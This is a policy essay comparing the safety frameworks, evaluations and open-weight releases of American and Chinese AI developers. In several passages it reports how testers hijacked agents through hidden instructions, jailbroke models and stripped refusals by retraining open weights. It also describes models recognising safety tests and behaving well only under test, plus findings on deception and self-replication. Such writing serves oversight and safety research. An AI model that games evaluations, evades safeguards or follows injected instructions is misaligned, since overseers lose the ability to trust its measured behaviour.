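A safety framework is meant to settle difficult decisions before a company faces them. The researcher Holden Karnofsky calls its core "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place.

The company first sets a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The company then runs dangerous-capability evaluations to see how close a model is to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, restrictions on who may use the model, or better protection against theft of its weights. Finally, someone has to decide whether the safeguards are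 good enough to continue.

Anthropic followed these steps with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its tests could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so the company treated the model as if it had. It strengthened the security of the weights and the defences against users who try to trick the model, then released the model.

The threshold needs a warning level below it, because models can improve between tests. Suppose a score of 80 marks real danger, models gain five points a month, and the company tests every three months. A model that scored 70 could reach 85 by the next test, so the company would need to start preparing at 65. If models improved twice as fast, it would need to start at 50 or test twice as often.

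The final decision to release a model is often the weakest step. A safety threshold has little effect if the people under the most commercial pressure can set it aside. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, criticises xAI for having no procedure linking a breached threshold to the release decision. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and at Google DeepMind it is unclear which body can stop a release without the executives' consent.

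### Who has a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had frameworks, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published one. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Chinese template for such a document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It is now at version 2.0. The first version has "yellow lines", which work like the warning level above, and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of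 control. Developers are supposed to predict a model's abilities before training it, test them before release and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

The Shanghai laboratory wrote the framework as an example for other developers and has used it to test models, but no leading Chinese company appears to have adopted it as policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the government could require developers to run the laboratory's tests on every new frontier model and report the results.

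Staff from Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. For dangers that would be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends the main parts of a safety framework: capability thresholds set in advance, tests before deployment, and ways to shut a system down. The report does not represent any company's position, so neither Alibaba nor MiniMax has promised to do any of this.

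### Promises made in Seoul and in China

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese developers promised to write safety frameworks: MiniMax, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and 01.AI. Seventeen other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the same commitments. The companies agreed to decide what level of risk was intolerable, to publish how they would handle the risks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level.

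By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework they had promised, and neither had five of the other 17. Z.ai still had no framework in mid-2026, two years after Seoul. A lack of staff may explain such a delay at a small start-up, but it is a poor excuse for a company worth billions of dollars on the stock market, as Z.ai already was by then.

The Chinese industry's own commitments, made in December 2024, are less demanding. The 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, promised to assess models before release, keep testing them, have people try to break them, and fix the problems they found. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". As Zhang and colleagues describe them, neither version includes a promise to stop.

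It is hard to tell whether companies keep these commitments. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot confirm that it did what it promised, though it may well have.

### The retreat from promises to pause

American developers published more safety promises than Chinese developers, then withdrew some of them. Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Version 3.0, issued in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company's safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which a careful company that pauses while its rivals continue loses customers and influence without preventing dangerous models from being built.

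OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI says it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce it. Google DeepMind says it may adopt some protections only if other developers do. Meta has also weakened its pledge, according to the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers accuse the industry of changing its standards after setting them.

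In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Neither offered to stop first, and their proposals did not define what would start or end the pause. The companies have a point about the limits of acting alone, but if every company will stop only when the others do, they can all keep their word without anyone stopping.

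The new versions are also hard to reconcile with the promises to halt that the companies made in Seoul, which did not mention competitors. Another danger in Anthropic's change, according to METR's policy director, is that without clear thresholds, risk can rise gradually with no single moment at which the company has to stop.

Anthropic announced its pretraining delay nine months after giving up its written pledge to pause, although no published rule required the delay. Weaker promises have not ruled out restraint, but they leave it up to the company, and outsiders have less to hold the company to if it chooses differently next time.

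### Military use

The American companies have more completely abandoned another promise, their ban on military uses of their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once had such bans, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed them and began to seek defence work, as xAI was already doing.

Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its written limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons when the government demanded unrestricted use. But those limits still allow a great deal. Press reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision. If the company cannot find out what the military does with its model, it will struggle to enforce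 its limits.

The US government accuses Chinese developers of military ties as well. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and the Commerce Department placed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces. Both companies deny the allegations, and neither a rival government's accusations nor the companies' denials are proof. The American companies' defence work is at least partly public, so people can argue about its terms, whereas in China they are still arguing about whether such work exists. Open weights complicate that argument further, because an army can download a model without any help from its developer.

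### Deferring to the state, and relying on law

The Future of Life Institute accuses DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of deferring entirely to government guidance, and calls this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity." There is good evidence for this, since none of the three has published a framework and the institute thinks their ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety.

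Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek seem to do more on safety than they publish, so "complete" is too strong. The institute itself found that Z.ai has systems for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models it uses internally, and that it builds some safety research into its products. It also found that Alibaba has both a safety team for its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and that DeepSeek's reported tests go beyond what the registration rules require.

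Deferring to the state could still be sensible if its rules covered the danger. They cover political content in great detail, but the binding rules contain little about models that help with a biological weapon or evade their developer's control, so a company that only follows them has no particular test to run for those risks. The developer is also likely to notice a new ability before any official does. Wang's promised standards could address some of these risks, but until they do, deference leaves the most serious ones to whatever a company chooses to do in private.

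People who distrust voluntary promises draw the opposite lesson from the American record and argue that only binding law is worth much. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's abandoned pledge as a reason to put frameworks into regulation. Legal deadlines seem to have had an effect, since the five American developers published fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. OpenAI released one designed to fit the three state laws on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, a bill OpenAI supported.

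But companies first adopted these frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its first one two years before California's governor signed SB 53, and 12 companies had frameworks before that law took effect. SB 53 also did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause in the second month after the law came into force. These laws can penalise a company for ignoring its framework, but they let it rewrite the framework, even to weaken it. Illinois, for example, will require the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes any weakening public.

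Binding rules improve on promises mainly when they specify what a company must do. China's registration system does this, but not for the risks that most concern people worried about catastrophe. Adding dangerous-capability evaluations to it, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would require fewer new rules and institutions than giving California the power to block a release. The Chinese government would have to use its power to block releases even when that delayed a national champion, and it has not yet had to make that choice over a catastrophic risk.

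American courts may give voluntary promises more force than companies intended. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a court to make it change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

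If Bonta wins, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them, because prosecutors could quote those promises against them. SB 53 limits the second effect by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

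## Safety testing and outside review

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish detailed accounts of their tests. The leading Chinese developers publish very little, so they do badly in comparisons that rely on public documents. A company that publishes no results for a model may never have tested it, or may have tested it privately, in which case the company can at least act on what it finds.

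### Two models compared

American developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and can run to more than a hundred pages. Chinese developers usually publish a technical report, which is mostly about how they built the model and how well it performs. The table compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 with Z.ai's technical report on GLM-5, both from the first half of 2026. The details come from the Future of Life Institute, which reviewed both documents and sent the companies a survey.

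| Item | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Eleven experts probed the model; further tests on virology, evading DNA screening and designing sequences | No details |
| Cyberattacks | Three sets of hacking tasks, plus a simulated attack on a company network | One score, presented as a measure of ability |
| Automating AI research | Rate of progress between models, research tasks, staff surveys | Nothing |
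| Deception and misalignment | Behaviour audits, tests of covert sabotage, monitoring of training and internal use | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Two simulated influence campaigns | Nothing |
| Trials of whether the model helps people do harm | None for this model | Nothing |
| Outside testing before release | Britain's AISI, on hacking and misalignment | None, according to Z.ai |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | Nothing | Nothing |
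| Rewards for finding safety flaws | Up to $35,000 | No public programme |

The system card also explains how Anthropic got from its test results to a decision, so readers can assess the reasoning. On biological weapons, the experts found Opus 4.7 good at combining published research but weak on anything new. The model's protocols lacked depth, and it was too confident that the steps would work. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping with known weapons, so it required stronger protections. Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold for new weapons.

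Some of the tests are weaker than they look. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so that test can hardly measure any further improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all its tests of this kind are now too easy for the latest models. To decide whether a model could replace a senior researcher, the company relied partly on the judgement of its own responsible scaling officer, who talked to employees and watched how they worked. This is a sensible method, but outsiders cannot repeat it.

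System cards sometimes contain unwelcome results. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than its earlier models, though it found no evidence of severe cases.

The one relevant result Z.ai reported for GLM-5 was a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Opus 4.7 to assess danger, whereas Z.ai presented its score as an achievement and did not connect it to any risk. Leaving out the risk became harder to justify as scores rose. About six months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

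The institute found no mention of any of these dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. The American record is also uneven. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 gives no results on AI research and names no outside tester, though it reports that the model was more deceptive and manipulative than before.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses this kind of evidence to grade companies. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected information on nine companies across 37 indicators, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades. The French developer Mistral came last, with 0.33.

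| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
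| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of about one point. Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart, so knowing which company made a model is more informative than knowing its country of origin.

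The gap also depends on what the experts were grading. Anthropic leads Z.ai by 2.3 points in risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies say they have run. Its lead is only one point in current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta. The current harms score relies less on companies' own accounts and includes standard safety benchmarks, on which reviewers found Alibaba's results better than expected, and the record of real incidents. The incidents make the comparison harder to interpret, because reviewers marked Meta down for harm to children, including a $375 million jury finding. Still, Z.ai and Alibaba look considerably better when the evidence includes how their models behave, though DeepSeek does not because it also did poorly on the benchmarks.

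The institute relies mainly on public documents and cannot verify the companies' claims in them. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer its survey, and xAI also did not answer. Reviewers also decided for themselves how much each factor counted. If a company deserved an A for its internal tests and an F for outside testing, a reviewer who counted them equally would give it a C, while one who put three quarters of the weight on outside testing would give it a D. A difference of 0.01, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, is therefore not meaningful.

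Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as signing the European Union's code of practice and reporting to a G7 process, since China is not a G7 member. Another such indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but endorsing the call is a political position rather than a safety practice. To reduce the bias, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

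The reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of whether its graded model helps people cause harm, though Anthropic had run one for the previous version of Claude. The evidence sheets also list no independent review of any company's own safety tests. Meta's outside testers finished before the model was widely used inside the company. OpenAI's finished only afterward, and testing that late leaves the period of internal use largely unexamined.

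### Tests by Chinese institutes

China has experts in dangerous-capability evaluations, but the best-documented ones work outside the leading companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested Chinese and Western models against the yellow and red lines it wrote with Concordia AI. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow lines for self-replication or deception, but no model crossed those for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

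The February 2026 update of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses more complex hacking scenarios and tests whether one language model can persuade another. It also studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. This test is useful because companies such as MiniMax let agents edit their own harnesses. But the update covers only five risks. It omits collusion, as well as biological and chemical weapons, on which American companies have focused much of their testing.

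The laboratory has an interest in the results because it helped to write the standard and develops models itself. Its reassuring findings on hacking are also out of date, since they come from July 2025, more than a year before GLM-5.3. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is another Chinese set of tests for frontier risks, from Zeng's institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A leading Chinese company that wanted to test for these dangers could therefore start from existing tests.

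### What CAISI found

The most detailed public tests of Chinese models' safeguards come from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran the model on its own servers. Z.ai had not published its own results on hacking, agent security or safeguards against misuse.

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent will read and follow them. In a simulated office, the testers tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four malicious tasks delivered through emails, calendar entries or documents, and none succeeded. Against an automated system that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones.

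The results on misuse were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking that CAISI wrote, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing a working attack but contained no openly malicious wording, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

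Ten tasks are a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none out of ten. The comparison also favoured the American models in one respect, because CAISI tested their safeguards with the companies' extra filters switched on, while its copy of Z.ai's model ran without any filters used in Z.ai's own online service. Testing the model as downloaded is the right approach for open weights, because anyone can run it that way. Z.ai's online customers may get something safer.

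UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July and published their results a week after its launch. In one test, the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models completed it six and seven times.

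One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Even so, an attacker can try repeatedly, and Moonshot's safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American companies' extra filters to measure what the models could do, so the American models' higher scores don't show that customers could do more damage with them.

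### Who tests, and what they publish

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek served a government plan to assess foreign AI and secure American leadership, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This is a reason for caution, but CAISI's favourable findings on hijacking suggest that it does not simply look for faults. Britain's participation also makes the Kimi K3 test results more credible.

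The bigger problem is which results CAISI publishes, and when. A former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. CAISI also tests American models before release, but OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. The public can therefore learn more about a Chinese model's weaknesses than an American one's, even when CAISI has tested both.

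Some of CAISI's tests concern politics. In a 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often. It later found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. These results may matter to anyone choosing a model, but they don't show whether it could help with an attack.

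Companies also test each other's models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and lobbies for limits on Chinese AI, so it has an incentive to publicise this finding. But the finding agrees with what the government testers saw in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The paper also acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and cites a 17 September assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

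Models can tell when they are being tested, which is a growing problem for all these testers. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 2%.

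### What Z.ai did with GLM-5.3

Z.ai changed its approach in August. It delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

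The partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. ChinaTechNews reports that they and Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects. This work is useful, and it shows that outsiders examined the model before the public could download it. But it mostly measures how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws, which doesn't show whether its safeguards prevent misuse. Anthropic's test in September suggests that those safeguards were poor.

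In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a more demanding standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) explains that tests which only send prompts to a model give a lower bound on the danger. Once the weights are public, someone can retrain the model to remove its refusals or make it better at a harmful task. Developers should therefore try this before release and measure what the altered model can do. Auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal states for the same reason.

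Under the framework, more capable models need more thorough testing. A model more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one at about the same level would need standardised tests, and one well below the frontier could have a simpler evaluation. Developers should test again whenever they make an important change to the training data, architecture, tools or release method. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk.

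The framework, which Z.ai helped to write, presents the company's GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release, in which security partners evaluated the model under controlled conditions. Unless those partners could also modify the model and look inside it, their evaluation fell short of the full-access audit that the framework recommends. Z.ai's next release will be a better test of whether the company follows the framework.

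### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers at American companies have usually had little time and limited freedom to publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks before a release. The testers of GPT-5.5 included the American and British government institutes and the specialist organisations Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. Some received versions that refused fewer requests. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release, and OpenAI has the final say on what goes into the system card. It offers to pay testers whatever their results, and some decline.

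Embedded evaluators, who have access close to an employee's, are meant to see more than other outside reviewers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI made similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

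| Arrangement | Access | Publication | The company's powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers of GPT-5.5 | At most three weeks at a time before release | After OpenAI's review | Can redact findings and decides what the system card says |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR's own reports | Can require narrow redactions but not veto a report |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Independent | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

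Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish, so METR's terms are the exception even there.

A reviewer inside the company can examine things that a three-week test of a finished model misses, such as how staff use unreleased models and whether they follow the company's rules. METR relied on such information to estimate how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR also formally has somewhat more freedom at Anthropic than the assessors have at OpenAI. OpenAI can only request that a report be delayed, but a delay could matter a good deal if the report contained a warning about a model that was about to come out.

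The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power and independence. An examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot make the examiner leave. METR can publish what it finds, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything and has access only because Anthropic invited it. Amodei's proposed law would fix part of this by making such access compulsory. METR works at both companies, which should help it compare them but also makes outside review depend heavily on one nonprofit.

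No Chinese developer appears to have announced a similar arrangement, though one could exist privately. The closest known equivalent is Z.ai's work with security partners on GLM-5.3, which reportedly examined the model's ability to find software flaws, not how Z.ai uses its models internally. Chinese regulators assess public chatbots before launch, but mainly for content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has suitable tests and could carry out such a review if a company or the government gave it access.

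### Less testing or less disclosure

Chinese developers almost certainly test more than they publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but the technical report gives no details of them. DeepSeek has also not published the results of its reported tests. An F in risk assessment therefore makes these companies look more careless than they are.

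When a developer publishes no results for a safety test, the chance that it ran the test depends on how often developers publish such results. Suppose half of all developers run a certain test. If 90% of those publish the results, a developer that publishes nothing has only a 9% chance of having run it. If 20% publish, the chance is 44%. American companies have to publish summaries of their risk assessments under California's law, and most were already doing so. A lack of published results from xAI is therefore stronger evidence that it didn't run a test than the same lack from DeepSeek.

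*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, nearly all of them built on GPT, Claude or Gemini. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The index uses "none found" for information the researchers could not find and "none" for things they had confirmed did not exist. Letter grades based on public documents do not show this distinction.

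Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of GLM-5 before release, so it did not simply leave them out of its published documents. The apparent lack of rewards for finding safety flaws is probably real too, because such programmes are hard to keep completely secret. A company can run one privately, as Anthropic does, but researchers need to know about it before they can take part.

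Weak safeguards are only modest evidence that a company did not test its model. If Z.ai had given GLM-5.2 the kind of hacking task that CAISI used, it would probably have noticed that the model did not refuse. So Z.ai either did not run such a test or released the model anyway, and publishing more would not have changed that. A developer of open weights might also have decided that refusals were not worth much effort, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

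Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of what the model could do, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, so both must have paid attention to their models' hacking abilities. There is no comparable sign that either has held back a model over biological weapons or loss of control. DeepSeek and Alibaba could reduce the uncertainty about themselves by answering the survey that Z.ai answered.

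## Open and restricted release of models

A danger that testers miss matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release their best models this way. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to theirs, and Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos, its strongest model for hacking. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two of its models within hours, which no government could do to a model that people have already downloaded.

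### What a developer gives up

When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT, the request goes to servers the developer controls. Filters can check the request before the model answers it, and check the answer before the user sees it. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's requests, ban the account, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. None of this works when people run downloaded weights themselves, because their requests never reach the developer.

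A downloaded model still refuses dangerous requests if it was trained to, but users can retrain it to comply. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, written in December 2025, calls such guardrails trivial to remove. It cites as a warning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after its release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy eventually disappeared, but others still circulate widely.

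The size of the best open models limits who can run them. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Storing them would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and processing text requires more. Someone without such hardware has to rent it or use a hosting company, which may apply its own rules. The hardware requirement stops most amateurs from running the model themselves, but not a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

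Legitimate users also value the developer's lack of control over an open model. A company can run the model on its own servers, keeping confidential data there, and train it further for its own purposes. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Researchers can study the model's internal workings and test it without asking the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

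| Form of release | Example | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with enough chips | Offer a better version |
| General access to a service | Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | Filter, monitor, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Restricted access | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | The same, with far fewer users to watch |
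| Internal use | Anthropic's unreleased models | Staff and some evaluators | All of this, and decide what work the model does |

### Why many Chinese developers publish weights

Releasing weights for free helps an unfamiliar company find users quickly. OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens its American customers requested in August 2026 came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes companies that run the weights themselves and anyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of the whole market. But it shows that customers who can easily switch often choose a Chinese model. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

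Publishing a model's weights also builds its developer's reputation. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, reports that Kimi K3 became the first open model to beat every closed one in a blind coding test when it came first in the ranking for web interfaces. Open weights also let foreign companies that would never send their data to a server in Beijing run the model on their own servers.

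When a developer lacks the chips to serve more customers, it gives up little revenue by publishing its model for others to run on their own chips. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscribers after it launched K3 because it did not have enough compute to serve them.

Chinese officials approve of open release. The Beijing Municipal Government praised K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* before Moonshot had published the weights. Official praise makes open release more attractive, but it does not show that the state ordered companies to release their models openly, and commercial reasons would probably be enough for them to do so.

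Those reasons weaken once a company has its own customers and chips. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it presented as a rival to the best American models, but did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller Qwen models, and it can sell access through its cloud business. Moonshot still publishes its best weights but has started to attach conditions. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, companies that sell K3 as a service and earn more than a set amount have commercial obligations to Moonshot. Such a licence protects Moonshot's income but will not stop criminals from using the model.

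Alibaba's practice resembles that of OpenAI and Google, whose open models, gpt-oss and Gemma, are smaller than their best models. Nvidia and IBM also publish the weights of their Nemotron and Granite models. Both countries therefore have open and closed developers. The difference is that no leading American company publishes the weights of its strongest model.

### Filtering the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro

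In July, British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot published K3's weights within days. The company introduced K3.1 Pro in October. To try a safeguard that users cannot simply switch off, it removed material about hacking from the model's training.

According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found hacking-related material in its data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It had also found such material in its reinforcement learning tasks, some of which asked the model to look for vulnerabilities. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the general programming work.

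The company then compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. It used its own test, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that K3 had scored 33%. Moonshot published the filtered weights on 4 November.

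Because the two versions differed mainly in the filtering, the comparison is good evidence that filtering had an effect and that the effect was small. Without filtering, the score would have risen 57.5 points from K3's, and filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, which would matter to an attacker who had only one chance, but most attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two attempts with the filtered model would succeed 96% of the time, more often than a single attempt with the unfiltered model. In practice, a second attempt would help less than that, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

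The effect is modest, most likely because hacking and programming require much of the same knowledge. To fix a memory bug, for example, a model has to understand how the bug works, which is most of what it needs to exploit it. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, because a programming assistant does not need detailed knowledge of virology.

Users can also restore some of what Moonshot filtered out. K3.1 Pro can read a million tokens at once, so a user could include several textbooks on hacking in a prompt. Someone with more money could train the model on the missing material. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because collecting the data and building practice tasks would take more work than removing refusals. The published scores are only for the model as Moonshot released it, although the framework from Z.ai and Concordia AI calls for developers to test a retrained copy.

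Moonshot says it does not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This would not rule out an open model that matched but did not exceed Anthropic's Mythos, which is already at that frontier and is available only to vetted organisations. Such a model would give everyone an ability that Anthropic has tried to keep from the public.

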